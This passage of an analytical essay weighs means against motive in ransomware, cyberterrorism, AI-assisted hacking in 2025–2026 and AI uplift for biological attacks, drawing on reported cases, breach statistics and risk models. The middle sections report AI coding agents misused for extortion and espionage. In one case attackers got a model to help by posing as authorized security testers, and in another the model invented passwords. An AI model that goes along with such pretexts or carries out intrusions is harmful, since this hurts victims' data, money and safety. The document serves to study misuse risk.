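Rented ransomware brought in people who couldn't have built it themselves. A core team writes the program and licenses it to affiliates, who pay a fee or a share of each ransom. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) dates the first reports of such services to 2016 and their wide use to 2019, and finds that they gave less skilled criminals access to techniques that only highly skilled ones had used before. *Money Over Morals* (2023) describes how affiliates break into a victim's network and negotiate the ransom, while the operators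 control how payments are processed. Affiliates can also buy access to a network from brokers who specialize in break-ins.

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) cites a 2017 survey of illegal markets in which the median ransomware product cost $10.50, and puts the average payout from an organization in early 2021 at $312,493. The business was harder than these figures suggest, because attackers also needed a way into a company that would pay. Still, the paper estimates that the average payout was about 22 times the amount needed to make an attack worthwhile.

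Herley was sceptical about how much money hackers could make, and he mentioned ransomware only as a possibility that worked best on people without good backups. Ransomware has since become a large industry, so his doubts about the money now look wrong, but his reasoning has held up better. He said that turning access into money was the hard step, and ransomware made that step much easier. Break-ins that had been worthless became valuable because criminals could charge owners for the return of their files instead of finding a buyer, and could take payment in cryptocurrency instead of using money mules.

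Cheaper tools don't fully explain the growth of ransomware, because services that rent it out widened the pool of attackers just as cryptocurrency and a switch to richer victims were raising the rewards. The growth also hasn't been steady. Ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, even though the programs had not become scarce. Police had disrupted two of the largest groups, and more victims had refused to pay.

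Renting also separates the people who make the ransomware from those who choose the target. In May 2021 an affiliate of DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, and filling stations ran out of fuel. DarkSide responded that it only wanted money and would check its affiliates' targets in future. The group soon announced that it was closing, and the US government recovered much of the ransom.

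Some unintended harm has been fatal. In 2023 the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Attackers who target hospitals know they may endanger patients, so these deaths are evidence against the idea that profit-seekers reliably avoid killing. The estimated toll is still far below thousands, even though ransomware is widespread and these attackers used it recklessly.

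### Why terrorists have done so little with hacking

Experts have warned of deadly cyberattacks by terrorists since the 1990s. In *Against Cyberterrorism* (2011), the terrorism researcher Maura Conway argued that none had happened and that none was likely soon. One of her reasons was that terrorists lacked the skill. Of the 404 violent Islamists in Gambetta and Hertog's data, only eight were known to have trained in computing, or 4.5 percent of those whose subject of study was recorded. A group that hired outside hackers would risk infiltration and couldn't judge whether they were any good. Aum had a similar problem with its biologists.

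Conway also argues that hacking serves terrorists' aims less well than bombing. A power cut produces no spectacular pictures, and people may take it for an accident. If terrorists had caused the blackout that hit the northeastern United States in August 2003, she writes, it would have been "a spectacular failure", because nobody would have known it was an attack. Bombing a power station is easier than hacking one and produces more dramatic footage.

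Jacobsen (2022) adds in *Cyberterrorism* that violent extremists and hackers tend to be different people. Extremists become violent largely by imitating other violent people, while hackers enjoy solving technical puzzles. Would-be cyberterrorists also find it hard to build enough trust online to work together. If an attack comes, Jacobsen expects it to come from an antisocial figure like the Unabomber who has taught himself the necessary skills.

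Other researchers think the sceptics are too confident. *Beyond kinetic harm and towards a dynamic conceptualization of cyberterrorism* (2020) argues that free hacking tutorials and attack programs for sale are spreading the skills that terrorists used to lack. This is a fair response to the sceptics' argument about skill, but it doesn't address their argument about drama. In *Cyber Terrorism* (2020), Soesanto argues that the use of hacking to create terror is only beginning, and that defenders should judge an attack by how targeted and persistent it is, since they may never learn the attacker's motive.

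Soesanto's best example is a 14-year-old Polish boy who wanted to control the trams in the city of Łódź. After months of research and several night-time break-ins at a depot, he converted a television remote control to switch the tracks. In early 2008 he derailed four trams, injuring passengers. The police said he had treated the network like a giant train set. The case shows that a schoolboy with very little money can be a capable attacker. Luck and his lack of any wish to kill limited the harm. But the tram system was unusually easy to attack because it accepted commands from a modified remote control.

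Known terrorists have mostly used hacking to support other kinds of violence. In 2015 the Islamic State had a willing hacker in Ardit Ferizi, a 20-year-old from Kosovo, and it wanted a list of names. Ferizi broke into an American company's server and gave the group the details of about 1,300 soldiers and officials. Soesanto notes that this was the closest the US Justice Department had come to successfully prosecuting an act of cyberterrorism.

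Killing with a computer is also hard for skilled hackers. In December 2015, after months of preparation, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within about six hours. Governments may be saving deadlier methods for a war, but nothing on the criminal market has come close to giving a private buyer the power to kill thousands. The absence of cyberterrorism is therefore weak evidence about motive. Terrorists may have ignored hacking because they didn't want what it could do, and they might be much more interested in a tool that could reliably kill on a large scale.

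### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits his argument to criminals who want money, and much of it fails for other attackers. A thief can't live on an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts unless each attempt is almost free. Someone who wants to kill many people needs only one success and doesn't have to turn it into cash, so many attacks that Herley could safely tell defenders to neglect might still appeal to such a person. The fact that thousands of criminals leave unprofitable attacks unused is therefore no evidence that a would-be mass killer would do the same.

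A hacker's attempts still take time and carry risk, but in a country that tolerates him he can fail every day for years and try again. A person who fails to make a poison or a bomb may injure himself or attract the police, as Aum's engineers and many bomb-makers did. The argument from large numbers is therefore stronger for hacking than for weapons that need a laboratory, which may not attract as many attempts.

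Herley's idea of scalability applies more directly to pathogens. As with a worm, infecting a million people with a contagious pathogen may take its maker little more effort than infecting a hundred, and it may reach people he never meant to harm. Profit-seekers have little use for such a weapon, and the 2017 worms show why even a government might regret using one. But some defences against those worms have no equivalent in biology. Microsoft had the patch ready before WannaCry appeared, and one man stopped the main outbreak in an afternoon.

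Ransbotham and Mitra ask whether a scientist who finds a way to create a deadly disease should publish it. Their results give little reason to think publishing would be safe. Early disclosure of software flaws left the number of attacks about the same because defenders responded quickly. Firms can install a patch in days or weeks, but even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public.

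## Hacking with AI: what happened when skill became cheap

Before 2025, a hacker who rented ransomware still had to get into a network, work out what was on it and adapt when something failed. Those steps took skill or hired help. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a long series of actions with little supervision, began to do them in 2025 and were doing them cheaply by the autumn of 2026. Hacking ability became easier to get over those two years, while most criminals and spies presumably wanted much the same things as before. That makes the period the nearest thing to a natural experiment on AI misuse.

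The experiment is messy because defenders gained AI at the same time, international politics changed, and there is no comparable world without AI agents. WannaCry was a cleaner test of a single tool, but AI agents reached many kinds of attacker at once.

### What AI added for known attackers

Anthropic published some of the first detailed cases. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, chose files to steal and used the victims' financial records to set the ransom. Some demands exceeded $500,000. A skilled team could have done this without AI, but Claude let one person do it.

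The same report described someone in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have written the ransomware's main parts without Claude. AI had turned an unskilled person into a supplier, but the customers gained little, since criminals had been able to buy or rent ransomware for years.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. The group got the model to help by pretending to do authorized security testing. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made four to six important decisions per campaign. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. China has many professional hackers who could have attacked the same targets,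 so AI mainly saved the group labour.

In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login step, and the attacker abandoned better-defended networks for easier ones. Amazon thought an operation this large would once have needed a bigger and more skilled team, so this attacker probably couldn't have managed it without AI.

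By late 2026, an attacker hardly had to give an AI model instructions. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) recounts an attack on a health-care organization in Argentina, as described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it where or how to look. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw. A trained hacker could have found this well-known type of flaw by hand, but this attacker didn't need to know it existed.

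OpenAI's reports from 2025 mostly describe criminals and state groups using its models to speed up familiar methods. These cases are not a representative sample, because AI developers can observe only their own users, report only those they catch, and have a commercial interest in looking vigilant. People who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, leave no record with a developer. But in the reported cases where the motive is known, it was money or espionage, both of which were already common motives before AI.

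### The figures for autumn 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software made for authorized security testers that lets an AI model run much of an attack. They combined these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

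The agency added that the weaknesses were not new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. Yet it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The two statements are compatible if uplift means a better chance of completing a harmful task. An agent that checks every system for weaknesses without stopping will break into more of them than a human attacker with the same tools.

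On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The FBI had already said that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the framework that the NCSC considered most prominent.

Japan has the most detailed official count. Companies there must report serious leaks of personal data to the government within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) lists 2,094 such reports of unauthorized access between April 1 and October 16, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Its table uses preliminary monthly figures from the Personal Information Protection Commission.

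| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's and more than nine times April's. Very large leaks also became more common, so the increase wasn't limited to trivial incidents.

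*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the results of a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance companies about October. Most reported far more breaches, and many reported increases of 30 to 100 percent over the previous October or the rest of 2026. Booz Allen Hamilton's caseload rose 27 percent, Kroll's rose 72 percent, and Cisco's was more than double its average for the year. The Israeli company Sygnia saw attacks triple, and on October 29 it turned away as many victims as it had between January and June.

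Other companies saw much less change. Sophos and Huntress handled about as many incidents as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23 percent more hours. Rapid7's total rose 41 percent, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. All these companies sell protection or help after an attack, so they benefit from alarm. Requests for help also exaggerate the increase, because a victim that Sygnia turns away will call its competitors and may appear in several companies' figures. Counts of incidents handled are less prone to this double counting.

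### Whether cheaper tools caused the rise

The timing gives some support to the idea that attacks rose because they became easier to carry out. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests over the summer. Those break-ins show that the ability existed by then, but they don't settle any question about human motive, because nobody running the tests wanted the models to attack real systems. Yet in late September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches.

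If the frontier companies' models could already hack in the summer, but attacks rose only once criminals had ready-made frameworks and cheap models to run them on, then ease and price probably mattered more than what the best model could do. Herley's economics predicts this delay, since an attack goes unused until it costs less than it earns. But official statements lag behind events, so the summer may have been less quiet than it looked. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of November 3, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its marked rise to September.

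A change in the rules can't explain the Japanese figures, because companies there have had to report such leaks since 2022. Double counting is a more serious problem, since the commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. *Japan Declares Cybersecurity Emergency* (Pereira, 2026) reports that ransomware struck IDC Frontier, a cloud company owned by SoftBank, on October 8 and disrupted access to the data of 495 client organizations. If all 495 had filed a report by October 16, the remaining 335 reports would still come to 21 a day, twice the rate in September and six times the average for the previous fiscal year. Several of the largest leaks may also have come from this one attack, which may have exposed 6.09 million records at the railway company JR East alone.

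Better detection could account for part of the rise. The NCSC considers attacks with these frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may be catching a larger share of them. News of the attacks would also prompt companies to check their systems and find old breaches, which the Japanese table would count in the month they were reported. But if half of all breaches used to go unnoticed, perfect detection would only double the count, apart from a temporary backlog of old cases. That could explain the increase at many of the companies in the Reuters survey, and Japan's increase over September if double counting was at its worst, but not a sixfold increase over the previous year. Better detection also doesn't explain ransom demands, which victims notice without better software.

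International tension is a poor explanation for the autumn's rise in attacks, because much of the rise was in crime for profit, and companies in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan reported it at about the same time. Tension does give governments reasons to attack more, with or without AI, and it had already increased attacks before the autumn. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that 200 attacks on British critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026 had links to hostile states. Over the previous year, states were behind three-quarters of such attacks.

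Newly discovered flaws are another possible cause. On October 21, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The discovery may have contributed to attacks later that month, but it came too late to affect Japan's 830 reports. The NCSC also says attackers were using weaknesses that were already known.

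Japan offers another rough test, because its language used to make Japanese companies harder targets for foreign criminals. A convincing fake email, for example, required someone who wrote Japanese well. AI removes that obstacle, according to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*. If easier access to skill caused the rise, attacks should have grown more in Japan than in English-speaking countries, where language had never been much of an obstacle. That seems to have happened, and a vice-president at the security company TrendAI called Japan's increase unusually dramatic. The comparison is loose, though, because the Japanese figures count reports of leaked personal data, while the Reuters survey mostly covers cases that security companies worked on. Japan also has many outdated computer systems, and Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks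 Show How Hackers Use AI*, stresses that attackers still depended on old systems and weak security.

Easier access to offensive capabilities probably caused much of the increase. This explanation fits the timing, the variety of victims and the Japanese pattern better than the others do. Nobody can yet say what share of the increase AI caused, since most victims don't know whether their attacker used it.

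### Old criminals and new ones

The rise could have come from established criminals doing more or from new people joining them. In Japan, much of it seems to have come from established gangs. *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) reports that TrendAI attributed many of the attacks to the Russian-speaking groups LockBit and Qilin, sometimes with suspected North Korean help. CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. Groups that analysts can track usually have a history, so such lists will tend to miss newcomers.

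Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters about an American company that agreed to pay a ransom gang and tried to send the money. The gang replied that it was too busy and would get back to the company when it had capacity. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that AI had made break-ins so easy that negotiation became the slow step. If so, more help with break-ins would add little to this gang's income until it could automate negotiations too.

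The British ransomware seller was a newcomer, and the person behind the Argentine attack may have been another. But no public count shows how many of the autumn's attackers had never hacked anyone before. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. That description fits established attackers better than many new ones.

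The payment data are also inconclusive. Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, about 8 percent less than the year before, although gangs claimed to have attacked about 50 percent more victims. This could be because newcomers attacked poor targets, or because victims of established gangs increasingly refused to pay.

An established gang that attacks three times as often because attacks became easier was limited by means, just like a beginner who couldn't attack before. Whether the rise came from existing gangs or beginners therefore matters less for the dispute over means and motive than for the risk of catastrophic misuse. If most of the rise came from existing gangs, then easier access to hacking skill has so far drawn in few people with new aims, and the autumn's figures give little support to the fear that it would empower angry loners.

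### Money, outages and deaths

In the largest reported loss, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29. Reuters includes the theft in its account of a month of breaches blamed on AI tools, but doesn't explain what AI did in this case. The sum is more than half the damage that the White House attributed to NotPetya.

US transport officials will spend roughly $13 million to prevent one death, so by that measure a loss of $6 billion is equivalent to about 460 deaths. This overstates the harm, because the thieves now have the money, whereas NotPetya destroyed working computers. Still, even if nobody wanted a catastrophe, a few more thefts of this size would add up to a loss comparable to that from a catastrophic attack.

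Governments suffered as well. Martin writes that hackers using Artex reportedly compromised the European Commission in October. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had used AI (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Canada also reported AI attacks on its own systems. The NCSC described effects ranging from outages to full control of a victim's system. Johnson notes that defenders' rush to patch flaws found by AI seems to have caused some of a series of outages in the United States.

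None of these accounts describes a death or a lasting power or water outage. In early November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) still described AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure as something to expect within two years. The FBI's December 5 warning was about attackers targeting infrastructure, and an attacker can target a power company for months without cutting anyone's power.

Deaths from hacking can take a long time to become known. In June 2024 Qilin, one of the gangs that TrendAI later blamed for attacks in Japan, crippled Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. A year passed before a hospital trust said publicly that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Any deaths from hacking in October 2026 might still be unknown in December.

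Such deaths would probably fall far short of a catastrophe. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's estimate for American hospitals works out to between 7 and 11 deaths a year among Medicare patients. If attacks on hospitals became ten times as common but no more dangerous, they would kill about 70 to 110 Medicare patients a year. That would be a terrible crime wave, but causing thousands of deaths would take a much larger increase in attacks or a deadlier kind of attack.

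### What each side can claim

People who think means are the limit can point out that attack volume rose within weeks while the attackers' aims stayed much the same. The NCSC forecast in 2025 that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and intense, and it says this has happened. The rise is strong evidence against the view that everyone willing to hack was already hacking as much as they wanted to. It also undermines the reassuring argument that offensive tools had existed for decades without causing a flood of attacks, because those tools left the skilled steps to the user.

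Those who think motive is the limit can reply that harm grew where many people already had a motive. Before AI arrived, thousands of criminals wanted ransoms and intelligence agencies wanted secrets. Terrorists had access to the same frameworks and open-weight models, but none of the public accounts of the autumn attributes a deadly cyberattack to them. Criminals who could have broken into almost any poorly defended company overwhelmingly went after data and money.

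The second claim is weaker than the first, because few people can kill on a large scale by hacking, even with an AI agent. A tool that finds weak passwords doesn't remove the physical safeguards in a power station. The period was also short. Suppose 100,000 people (an invented figure) used hacking agents for three months and none tried to kill thousands. We could be 95 percent confident only that the yearly rate of such attempts was below about one in 8,300 users. That rate would be disastrous for a tool that could kill thousands.

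The rise could also slow. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Companies that patch old systems, or replace them after an attack, become harder targets. The NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The steady figures at Sophos and Huntress might reflect better-protected customers, though neither company's results prove this.

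### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

Several of these disagreements are about which part of a single product has changed:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The next table shows, with invented numbers, three ways breaches could triple. In the newcomers column, 20,000 beginners join 10,000 established attackers. The beginners succeed as often but do only $100,000 of damage per breach, because they hit smaller targets.

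| | Before | More attempts | Better success rate | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Breaches | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Average damage | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $233,000 |
| Total damage | $1 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $1.4 billion |

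The number of breaches is the same in all three cases, but total damage differs by a factor of two. Rapid7's figures, with more incidents but no more severe ones, look most like the newcomers column. They would also fit established gangs that had started attacking small companies they used to ignore, so severity is only a rough guide to who carried out the attacks.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues made a full-scale version of this calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine risk models, each covering one kind of attack, broken into steps. For each, they estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm. They measured an AI model's ability by its scores on two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts, and AI models imitating experts, then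 estimated how a given score would affect each factor. A simulation combined their estimates by repeatedly drawing values at random, which produced a range of results. In these risk models, AI made attacks faster and more effective and brought more targets within reach, but the source of the increase in risk varied by kind of attack.

The method's main advantage is that it makes people say where they disagree. Two experts may both expect damage to triple, one because of new attackers and the other because of better success rates, which would call for different defences. The method's main weakness is that it relies on test scores to estimate real-world damage. A score on a set of hacking problems can indicate whether a model finds flaws, but not how many people will decide to become criminals. Models also solved nearly all of Cybench soon afterwards, so its scores no longer distinguish the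 newest models.

If a model multiplies four terms, each known only to within a factor of three either way, and the errors are unrelated, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine either way. If all four errors run in the same direction, the product can be off by a factor of 81. The autumn's figures can help correct such models, but most are counts of breaches, which test only the product of the first three terms.

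The terms also affect one another. More attackers will compete for the same poorly protected companies, which lowers each one's chance of success, and a gang too busy to collect its ransoms gains nothing from another break-in. In both cases, simple multiplication will exaggerate the damage. It can also understate the damage, because the average depends heavily on rare disasters. One theft the size of Binance's would add $6 billion to any column of the table, twice the largest total in it.

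For attackers who want mass death, the first term is almost pure guesswork. Analysts can count ransomware gangs from their victims, websites and payments, but people who have never tried an attack leave no such evidence. A better estimate of how often AI agents succeed would not reduce this uncertainty.

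## AI and biological attack: trials, known cases and risk estimates

Nobody is publicly known to have released a pathogen with AI's help, so analysts can't count AI-assisted biological attacks the way they count hacked companies. Researchers have instead tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, and have separately estimated how many people would use that help to kill.

### A trial in a real laboratory

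*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety rules and how to use AI models, but no biology.

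The five tasks together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was practice in measuring tiny amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last task was measuring RNA. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent).

Too few people succeeded for us to conclude much from this comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

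Most of the other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. AI users also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.6. Amodei thought that in mid-2025 models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success, and the range includes a doubling but not a tripling.

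The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and chemicals to use, and novices may not know enough to spot these errors. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like. These results fit the view that tacit knowledge holds amateurs back. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be easier to acquire alone than experts assume.

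An attacker would face a harder job than these participants did. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately. They also paid people to keep coming, and 84 percent attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. However, the sessions totaled only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

### Other tests and newer models

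AI helps novices much more with work they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who used only the internet. An earlier RAND trial with 2023 models found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. AI therefore seems to have become more useful for planning between 2023 and 2025, but none of these tests required anyone to carry out a plan.

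Developers acted before the laboratory results were available. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. These precautionary judgements concerned what the companies couldn't rule out and what the next models might do, so Hong and colleagues' results don't show that either company was wrong.

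The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case, and mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences. Such systems would help with one of the main problems that AI users had. Physical technique may be harder to teach, but 40 percent of AI users never uploaded a photograph of their work. In a report for GovAI, Luca Righetti imagines a model that watches through a camera and corrects the user's technique as they work. Such a model might teach some of the skill that participants looked for on YouTube.

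### Violent people who consulted chatbots

Guy Edward Bartkus, the pro-mortalist who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025, had asked an AI chat program about explosives, according to federal investigators. Prosecutors charged another man with sending him large amounts of explosive material, and said the two had experimented together in Bartkus's garage. Bomb-making instructions were available long before chatbots, so AI may have saved him some time, but no public evidence suggests that he needed AI to build the bomb.

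Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, asked ChatGPT about explosives before he blew up a rented Tesla truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on January 1, 2025. He shot himself, and the blast slightly injured seven other people. OpenAI said its model had given him information that was already public. With his military training, he could probably have planned the attack without ChatGPT.

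In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about violence. The attacker used guns, and no public evidence suggests that the chatbot made the shooting easier.

These cases show that some people talk to chatbots before they attack. Righetti cites Palm Springs as a sign that people whose ideologies might justify an epidemic have begun to experiment with AI. Bartkus held nearly the most extreme view on Torres's list, but his known questions to AI were about a bomb. This gives some support to the objection that violent people don't look for the deadliest method. But an untrained person who tried to make a virus in 2025 would probably have failed even with AI, so we can't infer from his choice of a bomb what he would have done if a virus had been easy to make.

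### Righetti's model

To turn results like these into an estimate of risk, Righetti's GovAI report multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

The model covers only deliberate epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started by one person or a group of up to five. It leaves out governments, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and diseases such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person.

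A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment, which Righetti estimates at $10,000 to $100,000. L is the share of them who could make a virus about as complex as influenza in a proper laboratory. O is the share of those who would also get the materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. The report's summary table mislabels O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but in both the text and the arithmetic it is the share who succeed.

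R is the chance that an able person would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus for an attack. E is the chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20 percent because many viruses wouldn't spread well enough. D is the number of deaths from such an epidemic, on average 2.5 million.

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomized trial finds that AI lets an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make such a virus within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The next table shows the values before and after AI passes both tests.

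| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Yearly attempts per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yearly attempts per million with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

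Righetti leaves operational success unchanged, assuming that AI's help with planning cancels out the lower average ability of the people who now get that far. Righetti doubles the attempt rates of the two less trained groups because more people might try something that has become likely to work.

The models in the trial by Hong, Righetti and colleagues probably fell well short of the first test. AI users did 1.4 percentage points worse than the others at the core tasks, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The tasks were also easier than the ones Righetti had in mind.

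### How long people keep trying

Laboratory success depends heavily on patience. Righetti estimates that among people who put in at least a month, half drop out each time the required effort doubles:

Share still trying after t months = 1 ÷ t

By this rule, half would still be trying after two months, a quarter after four and about 8 percent after a year. The evidence for the curve is thin. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed 13 past plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and judged that at least 46 percent had lasted three months and 23 percent a year. Many of those plots ended in arrests, so the plotters might otherwise have continued longer. But abandoned plots rarely leave a record, which makes plotters seem more persistent than they are. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at dieters and people with New Year's resolutions. They gave up more slowly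 than the curve predicts, but their goals were much easier.

In the expert survey that Righetti used, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8 percent after three months of work, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after a year. These figures and the experts' estimates of how long people would persist imply that about 63 percent of successes would come from the small minority willing to work for a year or more.

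Righetti gives an example of how AI could change this. Suppose ten people would spend a month on a weapon, but only two of them would spend three months. A month gives a 10 percent chance of success, and three months give 50 percent. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.8. If AI compressed three months of work into one, all ten would have a 50 percent chance, and the expected number would be five. The number rises even though nobody becomes more willing to kill, because a 50 percent chance no longer takes more patience than most of them have.

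The model includes persistence in L instead of multiplying by it separately, so some of what it counts as ability is strength of motive.

### Where the attempt rates come from

The attempt rates are the hardest part of the model to justify, because no one has deliberately started an epidemic of this kind. Righetti compared such an attack with better-documented rare events. The table gives figures from the GovAI report's appendix, converted to yearly rates per million people.

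| Comparison | Yearly rate per million people |
|---|---|
| Science graduates who pursued a pathogen alone, 1993–2024 | 0.01 |
| Past plotters with science degrees who might have chosen an epidemic, 1970–2024 | 0.002 |
| Plots to kill a US president since the Second World War | 0.0025 |
| Public mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 0.015 |
| All mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 0.08 |
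| Murder-suicide attempts by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 0.3 |

The first row shows how Righetti calculated such rates. A database listed 13 cases in which individuals sought a biological agent other than a toxin. At least half of those whose education was known had a degree, which suggests that about 6.5 of the 13 were graduates. Dividing 6.5 by 20 million graduates and by 30 years gives roughly one case per 100 million graduates per year.

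Righetti also estimates the number of attempts from people's beliefs. Based on the relative sizes of online forums, about 450,000 Americans hold views that could justify an epidemic. Righetti then estimates how many hold those views in an extreme form, how often extremists in other movements act violently, and what share of violent extremists would choose to cause an epidemic. The middle estimate is one attempt every ten years in the United States, or about 0.0005 per million people. This leaves out anyone without an ideology, so Righetti treats it as too low.

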